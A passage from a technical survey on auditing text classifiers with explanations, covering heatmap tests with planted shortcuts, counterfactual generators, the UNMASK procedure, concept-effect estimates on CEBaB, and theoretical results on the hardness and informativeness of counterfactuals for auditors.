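All four methods highlighted the tag considerably even when the classifier ignored it. With dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal slightly better for the classifier that didn't use the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in that case would have had almost no reason to conclude that the classifier relied on it.

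Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two classifiers' heatmaps for images without the tag, since an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut may have only such images. They conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the problem. In their user study, people who had no warning about possible shortcuts didn't reliably reject the faulty classifiers.

The similarity scores are less clear than that conclusion. For three of the methods, they were between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers regard as weak or close to it, so the heatmaps did differ. But two normal classifiers might also produce different heatmaps if their training started from different random weights, and an auditor with one classifier has no second heatmap to compare.

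Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, addressed the first of these problems. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that used it as a shortcut and 100 that didn't. They then trained a detector to predict from an explanation which group its classifier came from, using 70 classifiers from each group for training and the other 30 for testing. An accuracy of 50% would mean the detector had learned nothing useful from the explanations.

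On simple pictures of 3D shapes, the detector was 98.7% to 100% accurate when it used heatmaps. It did almost as well on pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the planted signal, although people could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. On flat shapes, its overall accuracy was 72% to 83%. The researchers also found a weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for resemblance to the ideal and pure noise still scored 0.965, whereas the detector's accuracy fell from 82% with perfect heatmaps to 51% with noise.

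This shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. It doesn't show that an auditor could use the information, because the detector had learned from 70 classifiers with the same shortcut. To build a similar detector for a spam filter, someone would have to know the shortcut already and train many filters that use it. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the more pessimistic one is the better guide for an auditor with a single classifier.

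### Applying the test to counterfactuals

These experiments tested feature attribution and other methods, but much of their design would also work for counterfactual generators if the scoring changed. Under the ordered-pair rule, deleting either planted word breaks the pattern, so a minimal counterfactual should change only one of them. It would get a precision of 0.5 despite being a good answer. A fairer score would count how often the edit changes a planted word and nothing else.

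The choice of test texts matters even more. Suppose a negative review contains the planted word for "negative". SEDC can delete either the planted word or the review's own negative words, but whichever remains keeps the label negative. No small deletion changes the label, even though the classifier relies on the planted word whenever it appears. With balanced classes, this would happen in about half the test texts. Bastings and colleagues also ran their comparison on texts where the planted word always contradicted the original label, which would suit SEDC much better.

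In a real audit, too, removing the publisher's name from an article may leave the label unchanged if the name and the sensational wording both point to "fabricated". To test the name's effect, an auditor should look at how the probability changes, or try the name in articles that are otherwise close to the decision boundary.

Replacing the planted word with its opposite would change the label in every text, but Growing Net couldn't propose that edit because WordNet doesn't contain made-up words. Such a failure would be due more to the list of possible replacements than to the search. Researchers could tell these two causes apart by planting ordinary words that are already in the generator's word list.

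Counterfactuals have an advantage over heatmaps in avoiding false alarms. If a classifier ignores a tag, deleting only the tag can't change the predicted label, and an auditor can confirm this by running the classifier. An edit that also deletes other words could still mislead an auditor who doesn't restore the tag and rerun the classifier.

They have no such advantage when the shortcut is unknown. A deletion method can find a planted word only in texts that contain it. If an auditor samples a hundred reviews and none includes a rating like "8/10", SEDC can't reveal that the classifier relies on ratings. A method that inserts words could reveal it, but only if it happened to insert a rating.

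### From a pattern in the data to a pattern the model uses

A classifier may or may not use a statistical pattern in its training texts, such as spam messages containing more reply numbers than legitimate ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a procedure that looks for patterns in the data and then uses many edited texts to test whether a classifier depends on each one. It is a good example of how to use individual edits to support a claim about the model.

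Their main experiment is on natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had shown that classifiers take shortcuts on this task, tending to predict entailment when the sentences share many words and contradiction when the second contains a negation.

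The procedure first gives GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, small batches of examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the second sentence contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not". A program can run these lines on every text, so nobody has to judge whether a pattern is present. From 5,000 sentence pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing faulty lines and near-duplicates left 172.

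A statistical screening then finds the candidates that go with a particular label. It uses the odds ratio,

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of texts with the pattern that do and don't have the label, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for texts without the pattern. Suppose 3,000 pairs are split equally among the three labels, and a negation appears in the second sentence of 316 contradictions and 280 other pairs. The odds ratio is then (316/280) / (684/1,720), or about 2.8, which is close to the 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava report for negation. Candidates need a ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant result, with a correction for the number of tests, and must pass again on data held back for the purpose. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.

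The next step is a quick check of whether the classifier still predicts "contradiction" unusually often for pairs that contain a negation but are *not* contradictions. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa. But pairs with negations may be harder for other reasons, so the check can't establish that the negation causes the errors.

The last step tests for a causal effect. GPT-4o edits each text to remove the pattern while keeping its meaning, and the Python line confirms that the pattern has gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited text without knowing the original label, and the procedure rejects the edit if the two labels differ. For each accepted pair, it calculates

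$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the original, $x'_j$ the edited text and $p(y \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for the label $y$ that goes with the pattern. It counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The t-test compares the average change with how much the changes vary from text to text:

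$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta p}}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ changes.

### Which patterns the classifiers used

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same patterns in all three training runs of each model. The column for the change in probability shows values for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
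|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% of distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
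| Negation in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in first, "no" or "none" in second | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in first, "never" or "always" in second | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
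| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

The nine patterns amount to roughly three general shortcuts. Three are versions of word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words such as "never" and "always", and one is about length.

A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern, but the last row is weak evidence for this. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it because the pattern has the strongest association in the data and was still rejected. However, BERT's average change of −7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that passed. The test had only 27 pairs and, by the researchers' own calculation, about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so it would be fairer to call the pattern "not confirmed" than "not used".

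The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. Both classifiers learned from the same data and received the same edited texts, but for the pattern with "there" or "is" in the first sentence, BERT's probability fell clearly while RoBERTa's hardly changed ($t = -0.11$). The data contain the pattern in both cases, so only a test on the classifier could have revealed the difference. The evidence is weaker for the other two patterns that only BERT passed, because RoBERTa's results changed in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

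All of this depends on the edits preserving the text's meaning. A reviewer examined 50 accepted edits from this experiment and judged that 45 preserved the correct label. The other five were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely". The reviewer also examined 50 accepted edits from an experiment on toxic comments and judged that 49 preserved the correct label.

An error rate of one in ten could still matter. If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label and BERT's probability fell by 80 points on each, those edits alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as several effects in the table. The borderline cases probably had much smaller effects. Changed meanings should also have affected RoBERTa, so they are an unlikely explanation for the patterns that affected only BERT.

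Results on HANS, a test set with many pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, independently support the word-overlap patterns. On pairs that share their words but aren't entailments, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%, yet the edits confirmed the overlap patterns for both classifiers. Confirming a pattern doesn't show how many errors it causes, so an auditor has to measure those separately.

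The edits can also leave part of a shortcut in place. In one pair about temples in Nepal, the second sentence rules out the pagoda form because "no one knows" how to build it. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot use" the form because the style "is unknown". The Python line no longer detects a negation, because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", this edit understates how much BERT relies on negation.

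Other edits change too much. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them at once, and the Nepal edit removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. An auditor could add control edits that rewrite a text just as heavily but keep the pattern. If those lower the probability by nearly as much, the pattern isn't the main cause.

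On the toxic comments, the test confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered it by 49. This suggests that BERT rates comments as more toxic because they mention certain groups, which matters to an auditor looking for unequal treatment. When GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed the test for BERT.

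### Why the test confirmed nothing for sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews with BERT. The screening found ten patterns in each of two datasets, nearly all of them lists of words like "superb" and "excellent" or "terrible" and "worst". Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average changes were 0.26 points on short reviews and 0.67 on long ones.

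This result suggests that BERT doesn't depend on particular words such as "excellent", but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them when they appear. The edits had to keep the review positive, so GPT-4o had to express the same opinion in other words, which BERT evidently recognised as positive too. Replacing "best" with "worst" in the same review would change its meaning, and may well change its label.

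Small changes in probability also call for caution, because classifiers are often nearly certain about long reviews and probabilities close to 100% move very little. If a classifier's log-odds for "positive" fell from 8 to 5, a large change, the probability would fall only from 99.97% to 99.33%. The test would ignore that 0.6-point drop because its minimum is 3 points. Auditors who can see probabilities should look at log-odds as well. The sentiment result also comes from a single training run, and the reviewer's 100 edits didn't include any film reviews.

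To use the procedure on a spam filter, an auditor would need labelled messages and the filter's probabilities, but not its weights. Ravuru and Srivastava spent less than $10 on language models for a full run on sentence pairs. The procedure would work well for patterns that a line of Python can detect, such as reply numbers or abbreviations. It is less suitable for fake news, where shortcuts based on topic or style are among the most likely, because the researchers acknowledge it can't find shortcuts of that kind.

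### Measuring the effect of a named concept

Some properties of a text are easy for people to name but hard to express as a line of Python. Whether a restaurant review praises the food is one example. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, handles such concepts with edits by people. It starts from 2,299 real restaurant reviews, and editors rewrote them to change what they say about the food, service, ambiance or noise while leaving the rest alone. The average effect of a change in concept on a classifier $f$ that predicts one to five stars is

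$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(x'_i) - f(x_i) \right)$$

where $x'_i$ is the edited version of review $x_i$.

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) calculated these effects for a simple classifier built on BERT's encodings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.83 stars, and the same change in noise level raised it by 0.73. These figures are more useful for claims about the model than a collection of individual counterfactuals, because they measure how much each concept matters across many reviews.

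However, an average can hide effects that cancel out. If changing a country's name raised the rating of half the reviews by one star and lowered the rest by one star, the average effect would be zero. An auditor should therefore also report the average absolute change.

Human editing is expensive, and for some concepts there may be no sensible edit. Lemberger and Saillenfest therefore proposed editing the classifier's encoding of a text instead. They find the directions in the encoding from which a linear model can predict the concept, and split each encoding $x$ into a part $x^{\parallel}$ along those directions and a remainder $x^{\perp}$. They keep the remainder and replace the other part with the value they would expect in a text with the desired concept:

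$$x_{\text{new}} = \left( W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z),\; x^{\perp} \right)$$

Here $z$ is the desired value, such as "good food", and the estimates of $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ come from linear regression on texts that have that value. Like the opaque generators, this method changes numbers that people can't read, but it doesn't decode the result into words, so the auditor gets no new text to inspect or resubmit.

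CEBaB's human edits make it possible to check estimates of the average effect, in stars, of changing each aspect from bad to good.

| Aspect | Human edits | Edited encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The order is right, but the estimate for service is almost 50% too high. The estimates for individual reviews are rougher. Their average error in the direction of the change across the five possible ratings was 0.87, compared with 1.00 for random guesses. A much simpler approach, which picks another real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and compares the two predictions, had a slightly lower error of 0.83. Edited encodings did better than this approach when the size of the change also counted.

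A second experiment showed a more serious limitation, which is that the encoding method can miss most of the effect of a text edit. Lemberger and Saillenfest trained classifiers to identify a person's mood from artificial sentences, then changed the person's gender both in the text and in the encoding. They measured the average absolute change in the predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training data linked women with joy, the text edits had an average effect of 0.225 and the encoding method estimated 0.280. Without that link, the text edits still had an effect of 0.159, but the method estimated only 0.013.

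The second classifier had no consistent gender bias to learn, but gender still affected its output differently from sentence to sentence. The encoding method mostly missed that variation. An auditor who used it might therefore conclude that a classifier treats men and women alike on average, and miss that a single pronoun could change the label an individual writer gets. When the text can be sensibly edited, running the classifier on the edited version is the safer way to check for this.

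## What can be proved about auditing with explanations

A proof covers every classifier that meets its assumptions, not only the ones tested in an experiment. In the most encouraging result for auditors, Yadav and colleagues proved that a single exact counterfactual reveals whether a linear classifier uses a particular word. The results for more complex classifiers are mostly discouraging, though some apply to text less directly than they seem to.

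### One counterfactual for a linear filter

Without explanations, an auditor can test whether a spam filter is sensitive to a word by submitting random pairs of messages that differ only in that word. If the filter gives different labels to a share $\epsilon$ of all such pairs, the chance that $n$ random pairs all get matching labels is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. To bring this chance down to $\delta$, the auditor needs

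$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 messages. The test works for any classifier, but rare effects make it expensive. If the word changes the label in only one pair in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 pairs.

A linear filter adds a fixed number, called the bias, to the weighted sum of a message's word counts. Suppose it marks a message as spam when the total is zero or more. The boundary between spam and legitimate messages is then flat, so the shortest path from a message $x$ to the boundary meets it at a right angle. If $x'$ is the nearest counterfactual, $x - x'$ is therefore parallel to the weight vector $w$, and the counts that change are those of all the words with nonzero weights, and only those.

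For example, take a filter that knows three words, with weights of 2 for "free", −1 for "meeting" and 0 for "zebra", and a bias of −1. A message that contains "free" once scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it is spam. The nearest point on the boundary is

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w = (1, 0, 0) - \frac{1}{5}(2, -1, 0) = (0.6,\; 0.2,\; 0)$$

and the label changes just beyond it. The count of "free" has gone down, "meeting" has gone up and "zebra" hasn't moved, so the auditor can tell that the filter uses the first two words and ignores the third.

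The auditor can recover the whole filter. The boundary passes through $x'$ at right angles to $x - x' = (0.4, -0.2, 0)$, so its equation is 0.4 × free − 0.2 × meeting = 0.2. Multiplying by five gives 2 × free − meeting − 1 = 0, which is the original rule. A provider who returns exact counterfactuals for a linear filter therefore effectively reveals its weights. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the provider's wish to keep the model confidential, and suggest that cryptographic proofs might help.

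The theorem has demanding assumptions. The auditor has to know that the filter is linear, the provider has to answer truthfully, and the inputs have to be free to take any numerical value. The counterfactual also has to be exactly the nearest one in straight-line distance. If the provider instead minimised the sum of the changes to the counts, the nearest boundary point would be (0.5, 0, 0), and the auditor would learn nothing about "meeting".

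Other explanations help less, even with a truthful provider. An anchor is a region around an input in which all or nearly all inputs get the same label. Yadav and colleagues audit a linear classifier with anchors, and in the worst case the number of queries they need grows with the number of features, much as it does when learning the classifier from labels alone. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, random pairs could easily take fewer queries than anchors.

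An explanation for a decision tree can list the tests the tree applied to the input. In the worst case, an auditor using these explanations has to explore the entire tree, but experiments went much better. On an income dataset, it took an average of 11 queries to show that a tree with 188 nodes used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. On a credit dataset, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

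### The same filter with real messages

The exact counterfactual contains "free" 0.6 times and "meeting" 0.2 times, so it isn't a message that anyone could read or send to the filter. If the provider returns only real messages, the nearest counterfactual deletes "free", which lowers the score to −1 and changes the label. Adding "meeting" once lowers the score only to 0, which still counts as spam, and adding it twice is a larger edit than deleting one word, so the auditor learns nothing about "meeting".

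A better search therefore wouldn't recover the lost information, because deleting "free" is the smallest edit to this message and even a perfect generator would return it. The gap between the exact counterfactual and the smallest edit is wider with a real vocabulary. Most words in a trained linear filter probably have some weight, so the exact counterfactual changes thousands of counts by tiny fractions, while the smallest edit to a real message may change one word.

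If the provider gives probabilities, the auditor can learn about words like "meeting" more easily, with one extra query per word and no explanation. In logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier, the score is the log-odds of spam. The original message has a score of 1, which corresponds to a spam probability of 73%. Adding "meeting" lowers the probability to 50%, which corresponds to a score of 0, so the word's weight must be −1. Adding "zebra" instead leaves the probability at 73%, so its weight is 0.

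This shortcut also works only if the filter is linear. In BERT, the effect of adding "meeting" depends on the rest of the message, so the auditor would have to repeat the test on many messages and average the results.

### When several counterfactuals are equally near

Suppose a filter marks a message as spam only if it contains both "free" and "prize". Deleting either word from a message with both changes the label, so there are two nearest counterfactuals. An auditor who receives only the one that deletes "free" could easily conclude that "prize" doesn't matter. If the filter instead marks a message as spam when it contains *either* word, deleting only "free" from the same message doesn't change the label, even though "free" alone would have been enough to mark it as spam. The auditor has to delete both words to change the label.

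Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the exact relationship between these cases. A sufficient set is a smallest set of features that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. A contrastive set is a smallest set of features that can change the label if everything else stays the same. For the message with both words, the sets are:

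| Filter's rule | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | {free, prize} | {free} and {prize} |
| Either word enough | {free} and {prize} | {free, prize} |

Each sufficient set shares at least one word with every contrastive set, and contains no more words than it needs to do so. Each contrastive set relates to the sufficient sets in the same way. An auditor with a complete list of one kind of set can therefore work out all the sets of the other kind without running the classifier again.

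One counterfactual doesn't provide a complete list, but it supports a limited version of the claim about the decision. If deleting "free" alone changes the label, no set of other words can guarantee the label, so every sufficient set must contain "free". If the smallest edit deletes two words, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them.

This reasoning is less useful when an edit can replace a word with any other word. Replacing "best" with "worst" in the Polanski review changes the label, so the position of "best" belongs to every sufficient set. But if replacing "of" with "worst" also changes the label, then the position of "of" belongs to every sufficient set too, and nobody would call "of" a reason for the positive label. Formal reasons therefore depend on which edits the definition allows.

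Ignatiev and colleagues also give an example in which the label depends on absent features. In a spam filter version of it, a message is spam if it contains both "free" and "prize", or if it contains "winner". A message that contains only "free" is legitimate. Adding "prize" or "winner" would make it spam, so there are again two nearest counterfactuals. The only sufficient set is the absence of both "prize" and "winner". A method that only deletes words would find no counterfactual.

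A complete counterfactual explanation would list both possibilities: "the message would have been spam if it had contained 'prize' or 'winner'". Finding every nearest counterfactual for a large classifier takes a lot of computation, and the list can be exponentially long. The researchers therefore propose a more practical explanation that specifies one change and the features that must stay the same to guarantee the new label. In this example, adding "prize" while keeping "free" makes the message spam whether or not it contains "winner". Adding "winner" makes it spam whatever else it contains.

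An ordinary counterfactual gives the label of a single edited text, while a proved explanation covers every message that meets its condition, so it also supports a claim about the model. Ignatiev and colleagues report that computing such explanations was practical for tree ensembles and for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. The program that computes them needs access to the model itself because it must account for inputs that nobody has submitted.

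### How hard it is to find the nearest text

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs about how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. It treats this as a yes-or-no question of whether any input within distance $k$ of the original gets a different label. These are some of the results for discrete inputs, such as the presence or absence of words.

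| Classifier | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of similar training texts | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees, such as a random forest | NP-hard |
| Linear classifier, where a ReLU network must also judge the edit plausible | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. If a problem is NP-complete, anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but no one knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones. An auditor can easily confirm that a four-word edit changes a random forest's label, but may have no feasible way to confirm that no three-word edit does.

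The last row matters for text because people usually want counterfactuals that read naturally. Finding the smallest edit for a linear filter is easy, but requiring the result to pass a neural network's check makes the problem hard in the worst case. Gilo and Markovitch impose a similar requirement by using GPT-2 to reject odd candidates.

Checking that someone else's explanation is correct can be difficult. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) covers several types of counterfactual explanation for classifiers that are known Boolean formulas. For some types, checking an explanation takes time proportional to the number of features. For others, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means a counterexample can quickly disprove an incorrect explanation, but no known method can quickly confirm every correct one.

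Settling for a nearly optimal counterfactual doesn't solve the problem in general. Artelt and colleagues studied the version that Wachter and colleagues use in practice, which minimises

$$\ell(h(x'), y') + \lambda\, \theta(x, x')$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output $h(x')$ is from the requested output $y'$, $\theta$ is the cost of the edit and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They proved that, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the best one. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest neighbours, all with yes-or-no inputs.

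This result probably matters little for text classifiers. Suppose we measure an edit by the number of features it changes. Two edits that both produce exactly the requested output then differ only in that number. With 10,000 yes-or-no features, the largest edit changes 10,000 times as many as the smallest, which is far below an exponential factor for a model of that size. An exponentially bad edit must therefore miss the requested output, so the difficulty is in finding *any* input that produces it. An auditor of a spam filter usually has plenty of messages with each label, so this part of the problem is already solved.

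Finding the smallest edit is still hard in the worst case as problems grow, but many messages are short. In a 20-word message, there are 20 ways to delete one word, 190 ways to delete two and 1,140 ways to delete three. An auditor can try all 1,350 and prove whether any deletion of up to three words changes the label. Trying every replacement is impractical because there are billions of ways to replace just two words.

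Artelt and colleagues accept that heuristic methods may still produce useful explanations, and they call for more research on average cases. They also note that the hardness results have little bearing on continuous inputs, such as the numbers that represent words inside BERT. The safest approach for an audit is to report which edits the search covered. An auditor can prove a claim such as "No deletion of up to three words changes the label", and another auditor can repeat the test.

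### What a counterfactual rules out

An explanation can be correct and still reveal almost nothing about the rest of the classifier's behaviour. An auditor can measure how much it reveals by counting the classifiers it rules out. Suppose the auditor knows that a filter labels a message spam if it contains both "free" and "prize", if it contains either word, or if it contains "free", regardless of "prize", but doesn't know which rule the filter uses. All three rules label a message with both words spam. If deleting "free" changes the label, the auditor can rule out the "either" rule. The auditor can then distinguish between the other two by submitting a message that contains "free" but not "prize".

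Yadav and colleagues turned this into a general procedure for a finite list of possible classifiers. The auditor keeps the classifiers that fit every answer so far, chooses the query that eliminates the most of them in the worst case, and stops when all that remain agree on the property being audited. This works well when the list contains three rules. But nobody can write out such a list for BERT, and far too many classifiers would remain after any feasible number of queries.

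Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied what happens when the set of possible classifiers is infinite. They start from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the classifier might be, and keep those that give the right output for the text being explained. They then keep only those for which the explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less flexible, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

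$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n} \,\right]$$

To calculate the complexity of a set of functions, one draws $n$ random inputs $x_i$, gives each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set that fits those labels best. The complexity is how well that function fits, on average over many repetitions. If the set fits random labels as well after the explanation as before, the explanation hasn't narrowed down the classifier's behaviour elsewhere.

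By this measure, an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the classifier could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth, because such functions can fit any random labels and still give the counterfactual its required label. SHAP explanations are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, so switching to feature attribution does not solve the problem.

The result changes if the auditor knows that the classifier is simple. A decision tree with at most three levels of tests has at most eight leaves, each of which gives one output. The original text uses one leaf, leaving seven to fit other inputs, and a counterfactual uses another, leaving six. A tree can fit some labellings of seven new inputs with seven free leaves but not with six, so the counterfactual is informative.

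A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is also informative, even when the classifier could be any continuous function. The guarantee describes a whole region, because every input closer to the original must have the original label. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods use heuristics and never give this guarantee. They suggest that providers should either disclose that the classifier is simple or robust, or supply explanations that hold throughout a region. The explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues propose seem to fit the second suggestion well.

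If changing "police" to "men" changes a review's label, the auditor has proved that the classifier labels those two texts differently, and one such pair may be enough to show that the provider has broken a rule. The theorem concerns what the pair reveals about other texts. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations provide no tangible information about complex classifiers and are hard to justify for auditing, which is too strong as a general verdict on counterfactuals.

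Even there, the measure is strict. By this measure, the labels of 1,000 random messages would also be uninformative, since a sufficiently flexible function can match them and give any label to other messages. Yet an auditor can use those labels to estimate the filter's error rate quite accurately. The auditor learns about the average over all messages but cannot predict the label of any particular new one. The test with 300 random pairs works the same way and requires no assumption about the kind of classifier.

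The proof also assumes that inputs have a continuous distribution, so a new input will never be identical to the counterfactual. But texts can repeat, and a short message such as "call me" may turn up many times. A counterfactual for such a text would rule out only a little of the behaviour that matters, because any single message is a tiny share of the total.

### Checking explanations from an untrusted provider

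The favourable theorem for linear filters assumes that the provider is truthful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* drops that assumption and examines how much data an auditor needs to check explanations when the auditor sees only a random sample and can't submit new texts.

The paper represents an explanation of a text $x$ as a local region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the real classifier $f$ there. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradient explanations do so implicitly. For instance, an explanation might claim that the filter marks nearly all messages containing both "free" and "prize" as spam. The local loss is the share of texts in the region for which the claim is wrong:

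$$L(x) = \Pr\left[\, g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x \,\right]$$

The auditor chooses an acceptable limit $\gamma$ and tries to estimate how often explanations exceed it. The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, which is the probability that a random text falls in the smallest local region of any explanation.

If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 messages will contain only about one message in the smallest region. Estimating the local loss there to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 740 messages from the region, and so about 7.4 million messages in all. An auditor might hope to avoid this by pooling rough estimates from many explanations. The lower bound proves that pooling can't solve the problem in general. For any auditing procedure, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which it will fail at least a third of the time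 if the sample is no larger than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two errors that the auditor is willing to tolerate, one in the limit $\gamma$ and one in the final estimate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed constants. When $\epsilon$ is small, the required sample is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$.

There is also a procedure that works if the regions are large enough. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations of the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

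$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}$$

texts, where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerated error in the limit and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerated error in the estimate. The sample again grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit of this kind is possible.

In high dimensions, the regions can be extremely small. The paper gives an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

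Texts don't lie on spheres, and the lower bound doesn't strictly apply to word counts either. Its proof requires every possible input to have at least one feature whose exact value almost never recurs in another input. Body weight would meet this condition, but the count of "zebra" is zero in nearly every message. An auditor who can't submit texts still faces the same basic obstacle of having to wait for suitable ones to turn up.

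Auditing is much easier when the auditor can submit texts to the classifier. The auditor can then check that a counterfactual is valid with one extra query, however complex the classifier is. A counterfactual makes a claim about only one other text, so the auditor doesn't need to sample a region. This is an advantage over feature attribution when the auditor doesn't trust the provider.

Checking minimality is much harder. Yadav and colleagues propose that the auditor sample inputs closer to the original than the provider's counterfactual. If one of them has the other label, it becomes the new candidate, and the auditor searches the smaller region around the original. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure doesn't always work well.

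For example, suppose the provider deletes four words from a 20-word message, but exactly one smaller deletion also changes the label. An auditor who tries 300 of the 1,350 smaller deletions at random has a 78% chance of missing it. For short messages, trying them all is better. A provider trying to hide an embarrassing counterfactual would have a better chance with longer texts, or with edits that replace words.

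Checking explanations sometimes takes more tests than auditing without them. An anchor comes with a claimed precision, the share of inputs in its region that have the same label. Verifying that share to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs from the region, according to Yadav and colleagues' formula. About 300 random pairs would detect a sensitivity of 1% without explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend direct testing when the provider is likely to lie about anchors.

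Checking the answers cannot reveal that a provider is answering every query with a different model from the one in use, because the labels and explanations would all be consistent with each other. This problem needs an institutional solution rather than a mathematical one, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries.

### When the provider and the auditor have opposed interests

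A provider can give an unhelpful explanation without lying. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to someone who may contest it. The bank has no incentive to choose the explanation that reveals most about its system.

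The argument depends on there being many possible explanations. The provider chooses the explanation method, the distance measure, the classifier and, for some methods, the reference data. Different choices produce different explanations, and usually no single one is uniquely correct, so an auditor who objects to the provider's choice has no standard for proving it wrong.

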